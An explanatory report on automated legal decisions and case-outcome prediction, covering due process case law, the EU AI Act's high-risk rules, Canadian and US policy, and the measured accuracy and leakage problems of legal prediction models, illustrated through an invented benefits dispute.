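# Automated legal decisions and case-outcome prediction: due process and the case for human review

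## What are automated legal decisions, and what does due process require?

An automated legal decision is a decision about a person's legal rights or duties that software makes, or largely determines, in a court, tribunal or public agency. It may set a pension, claim back a benefit, keep a defendant in jail before trial or fix a tax bill. Case-outcome prediction uses software to estimate how a court will rule, based on the text of the case or on recorded features such as the type of claim. Both raise the question of how due process applies when software is involved. Due process is the American term for the procedure the state owes people when it takes away their liberty, property or income, and courts worked out what it requires with human officials in mind.

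Much of the pressure to automate comes from the number of cases. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, reports that Brazil had about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023. The average Brazilian judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or eight to nine final rulings every working day.

### Five kinds of system

The simplest automated legal decisions come from programs with fixed rules. Programmers translate a statute or policy into if-then instructions, and the software uses a person's data to calculate an entitlement or a debt. The same inputs always give the same figure, and anyone with the code can trace how it was calculated. Australia's Robodebt scheme used this kind of program in the late 2010s. The social security agency took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the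 year, and claimed back any benefit that appeared too high based on that average, unless the person produced evidence to the contrary.

A statistical risk score uses other people's records to estimate how likely a person is to do something. Many American courts use one called the Public Safety Assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It assigns points for nine factors, including age, pending charges and earlier missed court dates, and converts the points into scores for the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The judge sees the scores before making the decision.

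Case-outcome prediction uses similar statistics to forecast what the court will do, rather than what the person before it will do. For example, researchers have trained models on past judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to predict from the statement of facts whether the Court found a violation. The legal scholar Irina Carnat notes in *Automation as Delegation of Power* that people also use such tools to forecast whether judges will agree to hear a case, and that the practice is usually called "predictive justice".

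Language models that draft rulings produce text, whereas the systems above produce a number or a category. AP (2026) reported in March that Nevada's employment agency was rolling out a Google-run tool to process appeals over unemployment benefits. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the state planned for the software to retrieve material from a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, then generate its answer from that material. Unlike a fixed-rule program, such a model samples from probabilities as it writes, so, as Ferrari and colleagues point out, the same request can produce different text each time.

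The last kind of system issues the decision itself. German tax law lets tax offices assess a return entirely by machine unless something in it calls for an official's attention. If the taxpayer writes anything in a designated free-text field, an official has to look at the return.

These kinds overlap. The first four differ in what the software produces, while a system that issues decisions is distinct because its output takes legal effect without human involvement. A fixed-rule program can issue decisions this way, and so could a language model. For much the same reason, the EU's AI Act ranks systems by the risk of their use and gives less weight to the technique.

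### One claim, from application to appeal

An invented dispute shows where each kind could be used. Joan Pell, a school cook, claims a means-tested allowance of $200 a week. The allowance falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in the same week. She receives it for 26 weeks while earning nothing, then finds work at $600 a week and claims nothing for the rest of the year. The following year she loses the job and claims the allowance again.

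A program applies fixed rules from the first payment, when it calculates the $200 allowance. It applies them again when the tax office sends the agency Pell's annual earnings of $15,600. Spread over 52 weeks, that is $300 a week, so the program treats her as having earned $300 in each week that she drew the allowance. This is $200 above the threshold, and the program deducts half of the excess, or $100 a week, which produces a debt of $2,600 when she actually owes nothing. A caseworker could make the same mistake, but the program makes it for every claimant with uneven earnings, and a programmer's choice to average has become, in practice, a rule that no legislature adopted. Carnat traces this point to Danielle Citron's 2008 article *Technological Due Process*, which argued that using automated systems amounts to delegating the power to make rules.

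Suppose the agency also scores claimants by their estimated likelihood of overpayment. Pell's score is high because people with broken work histories were overpaid more often in the past. The score moves her file to the top of the pile but doesn't determine whether she owes a debt. Quite possibly, nobody will ever tell her the score exists.

A caseworker would now write to Pell, propose to end the allowance and reclaim the $2,600, and wait for her reply. If the system issues the decision itself, Pell first learns of the debt from the decision letter, and her payments stop. The first official to open her file will be the one who hears her appeal, if she makes one.

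She does, and asks a legal aid office for help. The office has more applicants than lawyers, so it uses a case-outcome predictor, which estimates her chance of winning at one in five, and the office turns her away. The forecast has no legal force, but because of it she goes to her hearing without a lawyer. The agency's own lawyers might use the same tool to choose which appeals to settle.

At the hearing stage, a language model may draft the ruling before or after a person reaches an initial decision. The order matters a good deal, even though Pell could receive the same document either way. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive unemployment benefits* describes a system in which the model makes a recommendation first and a person then signs it or has it revised. This arrangement, in which nothing takes effect until a person acts, is known as human-in-the-loop.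 In Shenzhen, according to a study Carnat summarises, the judge reaches an initial decision first, a model then generates reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment.

### What the state owes her

In this report, due process has five parts. Notice means that Pell learns what the agency intends to do, and on what grounds, early enough to respond. A hearing lets her present her own evidence and arguments to the decision-maker. The decision-maker must be impartial, with no stake in the result and no earlier decision of their own to defend. Reasons tell her which rule and which facts produced the outcome, and an appeal lets someone else correct it. These parts depend on one another. For example, if the letter gives only "overpayment: $2,600", she can't know that the averaging caused the error, and she will probably bring the wrong evidence to the hearing.

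English courts, and courts in other countries that inherited the common law, reached much of this through two rules of "natural justice", which require that both sides be heard and that no one judge their own case. The rules can apply even where a statute does not mention them. In *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863), a local board had used its statutory power to pull down a half-built house, and the court held that it should have heard the owner first. The common law has been less demanding about giving reasons. English law still imposes no general duty to do so, though judges now require reasons in many settings.

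Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights covers criminal charges and disputes over "civil rights and obligations", which the European Court of Human Rights has interpreted to include many welfare benefits. It guarantees a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. An agency that lacks this independence may make the first decision if a court with adequate powers can review it.

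In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to provide due process, and the Fourteenth extends this requirement to the states. The leading case on benefits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New York City residents sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments, or were about to, without notice or a hearing. The city then adopted a fairly careful procedure. A caseworker had to discuss any doubts about eligibility with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree that payments should stop. The recipient then received a letter giving the reasons and had seven days to request a review by a higher official, who would accept a written statement. If that official confirmed the decision, payments stopped at once, and the recipient could have a full oral hearing only later.

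The Court found the procedure unconstitutional even though it already included notice, reasons and several layers of human review. Recipients could not appear before the official who decided their case, speak to that official or question the witnesses against them. The Court reasoned that many recipients could not write well enough to argue on paper, and that in writing they could not adjust their argument to the points that seemed to trouble the official. It also considered it unsafe to rely on the caseworker to speak for recipients, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against them.

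*Goldberg* held that a state must offer an evidentiary hearing before it ends welfare payments. Welfare is a statutory entitlement for those who qualify, so due process applies to its withdrawal, and cutting it off during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The recipient must have timely notice with detailed reasons, a chance to present evidence orally and cross-examine adverse witnesses, and an impartial decider who took no part in the decision under review. The recipient may also bring a lawyer, though the state need not supply one. The decider should state the reasons for the decision and the evidence relied on. A full trial or a formal opinion is unnecessary at this stage, partly because New York's existing rules, rather than *Goldberg* itself, provided a complete hearing afterwards, followed by judicial review.

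Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were ineligible, with little hope of recovering the money. He also complained that weighing interests gave no indication of how the next case would be decided.

The next big case came out the other way. George Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, told him by letter that it thought his disability had ceased, considered his written reply and ended the benefits. He could have an oral hearing only afterwards. Writing for the Supreme Court, Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors that fix how much procedure is due:

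1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, together with the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the extra safeguards would cost.

Lawyers often read the test as a rough inequality, in which a safeguard is due if the drop in the error rate, multiplied by the harm of an error, exceeds the safeguard's cost. If a prior hearing cut wrongful terminations from ten in a hundred to four, and each wrongful termination did $3,000 of harm, the hearing would be due if it cost less than $180 per case. Powell did not write this formula, and he cautioned that more was at stake than an ad hoc weighing of budgets against claimants. He also gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who had designed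 the procedure, which favors the agency.

On the private interest, Powell observed that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, though he conceded that a worker whose benefits were wrongly cut off could wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing. On the risk of error, he reasoned that disability decisions usually depend on medical reports, which are easier to assess on paper than a witness's honesty, and that the agency let claimants see the file and respond before the cutoff. The parties disputed how often claimants won on appeal, with figures ranging from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of appealed reconsiderations. Powell found these numbers relevant but not controlling, since claimants could add new evidence at every stage. Hearings on demand would also be expensive, because almost everyone would request one if they kept full benefits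 until it was held. The Court ruled against Eldridge. Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that the family had meanwhile lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and that parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

That outcome follows from the test, under which courts judge a procedure by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A procedure can therefore be constitutional and still fail a particular person. Pell is in a fairly favourable position because her allowance is means-tested, so *Goldberg* would give her an oral hearing before the payments stop. If she had been drawing disability insurance and the question had been the state of her back, the agency could have decided on the written evidence before holding a hearing.

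### Predicting a decision and justifying one

Suppose the predictor was right about Pell, and four in five appeals like hers do fail. A lawyer can act on that number, but it gives the tribunal no reason to dismiss her appeal, because it leaves open whether she earned anything in the 26 weeks at issue.

A prediction is correct if it matches what the court later decides, even if the court is wrong. A perfect forecast of a prejudiced tribunal's decisions would therefore reproduce its prejudice. A justification is correct if the law and the evidence support the result, even if every tribunal in the country would rule the other way. A forecaster may also use the judge's name or the claimant's postcode if they improve the forecast, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Goldberg* that a decision on eligibility "must rest solely on the legal rules and evidence adduced at the hearing". The duty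 to state reasons exists so that the decider can show it met this requirement.

Treating the law as a prediction of what courts will do is sensible when advising a client, but it doesn't work for a judge deciding a case. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, blurred this line in 1897 when he wrote that by "the law" he meant nothing more than prophecies of what the courts will do. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart later argued that a judge who consults a legal rule is looking for a standard to decide by and can hardly be forecasting their own ruling.

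Precedent is a harder case, since "courts have decided cases like this one in the claimant's favour" can serve as both a forecast and a reason. Some software finds similar cases so that judges can use those rulings as models. Ferrari and colleagues class this as a high-risk use of predictive AI, close to the core of judging. The difficulty is that lawyers consider two cases similar if the same legal principle governs both, while a statistical model matches cases by their recorded features or wording. The two kinds of similarity often coincide, but not always.

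Language models blur the line further, because they produce text that has the form of a justification by predicting one word after another. A draft ruling against Pell might cite the right regulation and repeat the $300 a week figure without anyone having asked whether she earned it. The Shenzhen practice avoids part of this problem because a judge decides first, but the model then writes the reasons for a decision it did not make. Human judges also reach a view early and have clerks write it up. In either case, the written reasons are the judge's own if the judge would change the result on finding that they did not hold.

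## Why does the law treat these systems as high-risk?

If Joan Pell lived in the European Union, the AI Act would class two of the systems in her dispute, the overpayment score and the model that drafts the ruling, as "high-risk". The Act, in force since August 2024, is the EU's general law on AI. High-risk is the second-highest of its four classes. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, places only "unacceptable risk" above it, a class of nine banned practices. The two lower classes are systems that mainly carry transparency duties, such as chatbots that must disclose that they are machines, and everything else, which the Act barely regulates. A court or agency may buy and use a high-risk system if it and the supplier meet a long list of duties.

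### The banned uses

Two of the nine bans, both in Article 5, matter most for the decisions discussed here. One prohibits social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or more harshly than their behaviour warrants. A benefits agency that lowered claimants' scores because of whom they associate with would risk breaking this ban.

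The other ban is on using AI to estimate the risk that a person will commit an offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example their reliability or likely behaviour. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

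A tool that ranks the residents of a district as likely burglars by age, address and debts is therefore illegal. A police tool that also weighs evidence that a particular man sold stolen goods last week is probably lawful but high-risk. Much depends on the word "solely", and the Act does not specify how much the extra facts must contribute to the estimate. A pretrial score like the Public Safety Assessment would probably be lawful in Europe, since pending charges and missed court dates are matters of record. But a defence lawyer could argue that an old missed court date has no direct link to any crime.

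### Courts, benefits, policing and borders

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas and the particular uses within each that make a system high-risk. The fullest interpretation of it so far is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission was due to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026 and published this draft for consultation on 19 May, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. It appears not to have adopted a final version, because Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called the guidance a draft on 12 November. Even final guidelines would not bind the courts that interpret the Act.

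Point 8(a) of the annex covers AI that a provider intends for a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, to use in researching and interpreting facts and law or in applying the law to a set of facts. In the European Commission's reading, either use is enough, even if the software doesn't recommend a result. A program that drafts judgments is high-risk, even if it drafts only small-claims decisions or orders to pay undisputed sums. Software that reads the facts of a case and picks the precedents that fit them is also high-risk, but keyword search is not.

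Whether a tool is high-risk depends on who uses it as well as what it does. Under the draft, a court-appointed psychologist may count as acting on the court's behalf, while an expert hired by a party counts as acting for that party. Lawyers' own tools fall outside point 8(a) for the same reason. If a company sold the same language model to a court for drafting judgments and to a law firm for drafting briefs, only the product sold to the court would be high-risk.

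The AI Act classifies a system by its "intended purpose". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition, which bases that purpose on the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documents. This approach works less well when a judge pastes a case file into a general chatbot that nobody sold for judging. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so a court could in principle become a provider without intending to.

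Arbitration and other alternatives to court count too if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. *Recital 61*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, gives bias, error and opacity as the reasons for including judicial tools. It also states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties themselves, and no article contains a matching ban on judgments made by machines.

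Point 5(a) covers decisions to grant, refuse, reduce, revoke or reclaim public benefits. The European Commission gives the example of a system that checks whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a caseworker. Software that only flags applications for possible fraud is also high-risk, even though a caseworker takes over every flagged file, because the flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or suspension. Pell's overpayment score works in much the same way.

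The law-enforcement entries cover lie detectors, tools that assess the reliability of evidence, estimates of a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim, and profiling during an investigation. For migration, the annex also lists lie detectors, risk assessments of people who want to enter or stay, and tools that help examine asylum, visa and residence applications. It includes systems that identify people at the border, except those that verify travel documents.

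Adding human involvement does not take a system off the high-risk list in Annex III. The Commission argues that a person's involvement does not change the software's purpose. Article 14 also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if promising that oversight exempted a system from the requirement.

The table applies these rules to Pell's dispute, as if it had arisen in the EU.

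| Software | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program that averages her yearly earnings | Probably outside the Act | It only carries out rules that people wrote |
| Overpayment score | High-risk | It profiles claimants and affects who faces investigation |
| Legal aid office's outcome predictor | Usually not high-risk | The office acts for a party |
| Agency lawyers' outcome predictor | Usually not high-risk | The lawyers act for a party |
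| Model that drafts the ruling on her appeal | High-risk | It applies the law to her facts for the decider |
| Program that assigns appeals by workload | Not high-risk | It does not assess the claim |

The program that caused Pell's false debt probably falls entirely outside the Act. An "AI system" must infer from its input how to generate an output, and the preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people, as Robodebt's averaging did. The distinction is narrow, because more elaborate expert systems, which draw conclusions from a stored body of rules, can count as AI.

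### The way out of the class

A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk class under Article 6(3). The system must pose no significant risk of harm, which includes, in the wording that Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* reproduces, "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
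- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never use this route, so Pell's overpayment score has no way out.

The European Commission's court examples show that a small added function can be enough to lose the exemption. Software that sorts incoming claims into contract and inheritance cases can be exempt, but not if it also recommends whether a claim is admissible, even if court staff check every recommendation. Software that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out overlooked facts can also be exempt, as long as it doesn't suggest how to assess those facts. A supplier can't keep the exemption by splitting a system into modules that each seem harmless, because the draft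 guidelines require the modules to be assessed together.

The Commission's draft exempts software that summarises medical reports for a caseworker deciding on healthcare benefits, partly because the caseworker must still review the relevant information in the reports. Human involvement can count in this limited way, as evidence that the software's task is narrow or preparatory. But a busy caseworker may stop opening the reports and decide from the summary alone. The exemption would still formally apply, since it depends on what the provider intended.

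Providers make this judgment about their own products. They must document it and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation. Lawmakers shortened the database entry in 2026 but kept the requirement to register.

### Duties and dates

For a system that stays in the class, the provider must:

- manage its risks throughout its working life;
- examine the training and test data for errors and bias;
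- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- tell the deployer how accurate it is and where it is likely to fail;
- design it so that people can oversee it;
- make it suitably accurate, robust and secure;
- check it against these requirements before sale, and register it.

The provider of court or benefits software carries out that check itself, with no outside inspector. The deployer (the court or agency) must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell those affected that it is using the system. A public body must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined for a breach.

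None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by the time of that update. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed, so the duties will apply then even if the other standards are not ready.

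The duties apply to a system that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Parliament and Council apply this grace period by type and model, so an agency could install a copy of a benefits system first sold in 2027 as late as 2029 and still have until August 2030. AI components already in place in the EU's large border and visa databases must comply by the end of 2030. The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone has no grace period and has applied since February 2025.

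### Canada and the United States

Canada grades systems more finely. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal agencies, requires an agency to complete a questionnaire before using a system. The answers place the system on one of four levels. At level I, a decision's effects are slight, brief and reversible. They are moderate and likely to be reversible at level II, high and hard to reverse at level III, and very high and irreversible at level IV. Software may issue the decision at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

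The directive also covers fixed-rule programs, so it would apply to the averaging program, which the AI Act probably doesn't cover. Its weakness is that the agency that wants the system fills in the questionnaire itself. The directive doesn't apply to the courts.

The US federal government divides AI into two classes, "high-impact" and everything else. Under a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. "Principal basis" is a higher threshold than the EU's for court software, where relevant assistance can be enough.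 The memorandum binds only federal executive agencies, so it doesn't cover Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals.

All three schemes classify systems by the effect of the decision. Accuracy doesn't move a system into a lighter class under any of them, even though the AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An accurate benefits system therefore carries the same duties as an inaccurate one, which makes sense if regulators can't tell which is which until someone has done the testing that the duties require.

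### The reasons behind the class

Article 7 of the AI Act lists the factors the Commission must consider before it adds a use to Annex III, and these are a fair guide to why the existing uses are there. They include how severe the harm could be, how many people one system could harm, whether people can opt out, whether the result is easy to reverse, and whether the deployer has more power or knowledge than the person affected.

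Legal decisions are risky by every one of these criteria. Pell lives on the allowance and can't take her claim to another agency. Winning later may not restore what she lost in the meantime. George Eldridge's family had already lost its home by the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided his case. The agency also holds the data and employs the lawyers. If it uses a statistical model, there may be no understandable explanation of why she scored high. The European Commission notes that this makes it hard to judge whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged.

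Most of this was true of benefits offices before computers. The state owes people due process because its decisions can have severe consequences, are backed by coercion, and are hard to put right. Those reasons also apply to caseworkers' decisions, so the case for extra duties when software is used rests mainly on its opacity and on the repetition of one fault across many files.

A program can repeat the same error in every case it decides. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a year and its caseworkers get 5 percent of them wrong, each independently of the others. About 500 people receive a wrong decision, and the total varies little from year to year (the standard deviation is about 22). Suppose instead that one program decides all the claims and has a 5 percent chance of containing a fault that makes every decision wrong. The expected number of errors is still 500, but the actual number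 is either zero or 10,000. An appeals office staffed for 500 mistakes can't handle 10,000, so people who need the money will wait longer for it.

When files share a fault, a single correction can repair them all, whereas retraining a hundred caseworkers is slow and uncertain. This is an advantage of automation only if somebody finds the fault. Logs, testing and monitoring are meant to find such faults, and the argument from repetition supports these duties more strongly than any others.

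### Is the class too broad, or too narrow?

Courts with heavy backlogs can reasonably object that software for drafting an order to pay an undisputed €300 phone bill carries the same duties as software for drafting a prison sentence. Delay also harms people, including the creditor waiting for the €300. If compliance added €200,000 to the price of a system, recovering that in the first year would take €4 a claim in a court with 50,000 such claims a year, but €400 a claim in a court with 500, which is more than the debt. Providers can spread the cost over many courts, but the burden is still heaviest for courts with few claims.

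This complaint relies too heavily on the word "undisputed", which in many payment procedures means only that the debtor did not reply, perhaps because the papers went to an old address. Small sums also matter more to people with little money, and when claims are small and numerous, a repeated fault can affect more of them before anyone pays for a lawyer. Small-claims software therefore probably belongs under some special regime. The complaint is right, however, that the duties should not be uniform, and Canada's levels show that a regulator can supervise routine decisions while imposing lighter requirements on them.

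The opposite complaint is that the high-risk class is too narrow because it leaves out tools used outside the courts. The predictor that led the legal aid office to turn Pell away probably carries none of the high-risk duties, though point 5(a) might apply if the office were a public authority deciding who qualifies for help. An insurer could use a similar tool to decide which injured people to offer a low settlement. Many of these disputes end before a judge sees them, so a forecast can determine what someone receives without influencing a judgment.

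There is a good reason not to regulate lawyers' tools when they produce arguments, because the other side can answer a brief and the judge can reject it. That reason is much weaker when the tool decides who gets a lawyer or what settlement to offer, because nobody reviews those choices and the person affected may not know that software played a part. Private users of these tools lack the state's power to compel, and a claimant can in theory find another lawyer, but someone turned away by the only free legal service in town is in much the same position as someone facing a government office.

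Since 2019, France has restricted one private use by making it a crime to reuse judges' published identities to analyse or predict their professional behaviour. This protects judges, but it does not help a claimant whom a lawyer turns away because of a forecast that omits the judge's name. A narrower rule to protect claimants would put duties on organisations that use predictions to ration legal help or set settlement offers, and would exempt research and drafting tools. The AI Act allows for such a rule, because the Commission can add uses within the eight existing areas of Annex III, which include the administration of justice.

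## How well can software predict the outcome of a case?

The legal aid office turned Joan Pell away because a program estimated her chance of winning at one in five. Such programs are usually more accurate than guessing, but often by only a few percentage points. Several well-known results come from models that used documents judges wrote after deciding the cases.

Developers start with past judgments and label each one with its outcome, such as win or loss. They turn the text into numbers. One method counts short phrases and gives extra weight to those that are frequent in one document but rare in the others. Another uses a language model to convert each document into a long list of numbers, so that documents with similar content get similar lists. A learning algorithm then identifies which patterns in these numbers tended to accompany wins or losses. Developers can also skip the training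 and ask a general-purpose language model to predict the winner from a description of the case.

Researchers test a model on cases they kept out of its training. If they pick those cases at random, the model can be tested on a ruling from March after training on rulings from the following June. In 2020 Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling split cases from the European Court of Human Rights both at random and by date, in a test where a coin toss would have been right 50 percent of the time. Their models averaged about 75 percent accuracy when the years were mixed, but only 58 to 68 percent when every test case was later than the training cases.

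### What a 70 percent score is worth

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right. It means little without the base rate, which is how often each outcome happens. If 65 of every 100 appeals succeed, a program that always predicts success is 65 percent accurate, and a model that scores 70 percent is five points better. The U.S. Supreme Court, for example, has historically ruled for the petitioner, the side that asks it to take the case, at least 66 percent of the time, according to Feldman (2026).

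The 70 percent model may still be more useful than those five points suggest. Suppose it correctly picks out 55 of the 65 appeals that succeed and 15 of the 35 that fail. The program that always answers "success" never picks out a failure. Researchers use a measure called macro-F1 to capture this difference. For each outcome they calculate precision (of the cases where the model predicted this outcome, the share where it was right) and recall (of the cases that really ended this way, the share the model found), and combine them:

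F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. Always predicting success scores 0.79 for successes and 0 for failures, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.39. The model scores 0.79 and 0.50, which gives 0.64.

How much weight the legal aid office should give to "one in five" depends on the model's calibration, which neither measure assesses. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 appeals it rates at one in five will succeed. An office that turns away everyone with that rating would therefore turn away about 20 people with winning cases for every 80 with losing ones, even though the ratings are accurate.

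### Identifying, classifying and forecasting

In a 2023 article, Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols separated three tasks that researchers tend to call prediction. Identifying an outcome means finding it in a text that states it, for example by locating "the appeal is dismissed" on the last page. Classifying a decided case means removing the verdict from a finished judgment and inferring it from the remaining text. Forecasting, which Pell's lawyers would need, means predicting the outcome using only documents that existed before the decision. In a 2023 survey of more than 150 papers on predicting judgments, Medvedeva and Pauline McBride found that only about 7 percent did any forecasting.

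Classification is easier than forecasting because judges usually write up the facts after they know the result, and they choose facts that support it. A sentence like "the claimant failed to report the accident" may be the judge's finding on a point that the parties disputed. Researchers call this leakage, which means that a model's input contains information that reveals the outcome and would not exist before the decision.

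In the 2016 study that made the field famous, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues trained a model to predict outcomes from the text of 584 European Court of Human Rights judgments with the verdicts removed. Half of the judgments had found a violation. The model was right 79 percent of the time on average, against 50 percent for guessing. Medvedeva and colleagues later trained models on documents from before the judgment and got worse results. Leakage probably explains part of the drop, since a judgment's text can hint at the outcome even without the verdict. Early documents also leave out evidence that the judges later hear, which may also have lowered accuracy.

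### The Employment Tribunal study

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues tried to measure leakage directly. They used 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One decision often settles several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, so they predicted the outcome of each of the 33,158 claims separately. The possible outcomes were win, loss and "other", which covered procedural results such as an order to send more evidence.

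The models received a few words describing the claim and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 words. A language model had written both from the finished judgment, and it also labelled the outcomes of the 32,030 training claims. A human expert labelled the outcomes of the 1,128 test claims after reading the full judgments.

The best model, which relied on three-word phrases, reached a macro-F1 of about 0.62. Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law scored about 0.51 from the same summaries. A general-purpose language model scored 0.47 with only the question in its prompt and 0.54 with five solved examples added.

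The experts found signs of leakage in 289 of the test claims, and nearly all the trained models did better on those than on the rest. Watson and colleagues then had a language model go through the 5,000 phrases that the best model used. It flagged 200 that seemed to give away the result, among them "claimant failed to". They ran three experiments with this list:

| What the model could use | Macro-F1 |
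|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 0.561 |
| All phrases in training, flagged ones deleted from the test | 0.609 |
| Flagged phrases deleted before training | 0.616 |

A model given only the 200 giveaway phrases still predicted outcomes better than the two lawyers. But removing those phrases from the full text before training lowered the model's score by less than one percentage point. The model had used the phrases because they were available, but the rest of the text contained clues that were almost as good.

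Any estimate of how good the clues elsewhere are depends on the list, which is rough. A law professor and a PhD candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases, and the professor agreed with the language model on only 53 percent of them. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is close to the ordinary name of a type of wage claim, and the type of claim is known before the hearing. The list probably includes some legitimate clues like this. It probably also misses some leaks among the other 4,800 phrases, so the score of 0.616 may still partly reflect leakage.

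Even with the flagged phrases removed, the model was reading a summary of what the tribunal had found to be true, so the result does not show that it can forecast outcomes. A lawyer advising a new client has a one-sided account and some emails, and much of the difficulty is guessing which witness the tribunal will believe. The comparison with the PhD students has the same weakness, because lawyers don't advise from an 80-word summary without asking questions.

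### Supreme Court forecasts

The U.S. Supreme Court is a better place to test forecasting because it publishes the briefs before it rules. In 2002, Theodore Ruger and colleagues predicted the outcomes of the coming term's cases. According to *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026), a simple statistical model with six features, such as the type of petitioner and the lower court the case came from, got 75 percent of the cases right. Legal experts got 59 percent right individually, or 66 percent when the experts on each case voted.

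In 2017, Daniel Katz and colleagues extended the approach to almost two centuries of decisions, training the model only on terms before the one it was predicting. It correctly predicted 70 percent of cases and 72 percent of the justices' individual votes. Over the past century, by their own comparison, it beat the best constant guess by nearly five points. Even this model may have had some leakage, because its features included when the Court ruled. A divided Court can take longer to decide, so the date may hint at the result. Stiglitz left the date out of his own model for that reason.

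He trained that model on the briefs, lower-court decisions and argument transcripts of about 1,000 cases since 2010, and kept the term that began in October 2024 for testing. The model predicted 82 percent of that term's cases correctly. FantasySCOTUS, a website where people compete to predict the Court's rulings, got 76 percent by pooling its players' guesses. That six-point difference is only about three cases in a term of fifty or sixty, so Stiglitz advises caution. The crowd did better on individual votes, predicting 80 percent correctly to the model's 74 percent. The site's founder, Josh Blackman, who worked with Katz, recalls in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the best players reached 85 percent when the algorithm got about 70 percent.

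### Cases the model may already know

A language model can also correctly predict the outcome of a decided case because the ruling was in its training data. This problem, called contamination, is harder to remove than leakage because the answer is stored in the model rather than in the test document.

In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten recent models the main yes-or-no question in each of 110 Supreme Court cases from before July 2025, all with a dissent. The models saw the facts and the question but not the ruling. On average they gave the Court's answer 91 percent of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 57 percent. Disputed cases should be harder than average, yet the models did better than Stiglitz's model or the FantasySCOTUS crowd. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly recalling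 the rulings, which seems right.

Telling a model to ignore a ruling it already knows does not make for a fair test of prediction. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of forecasting in general, cites evidence that models instructed to "forget" later events do not behave like models that never learned of them. A researcher can instead use an older model whose training ended before the rulings, but that tests outdated software. The other option is to wait for new rulings, which produces few cases.

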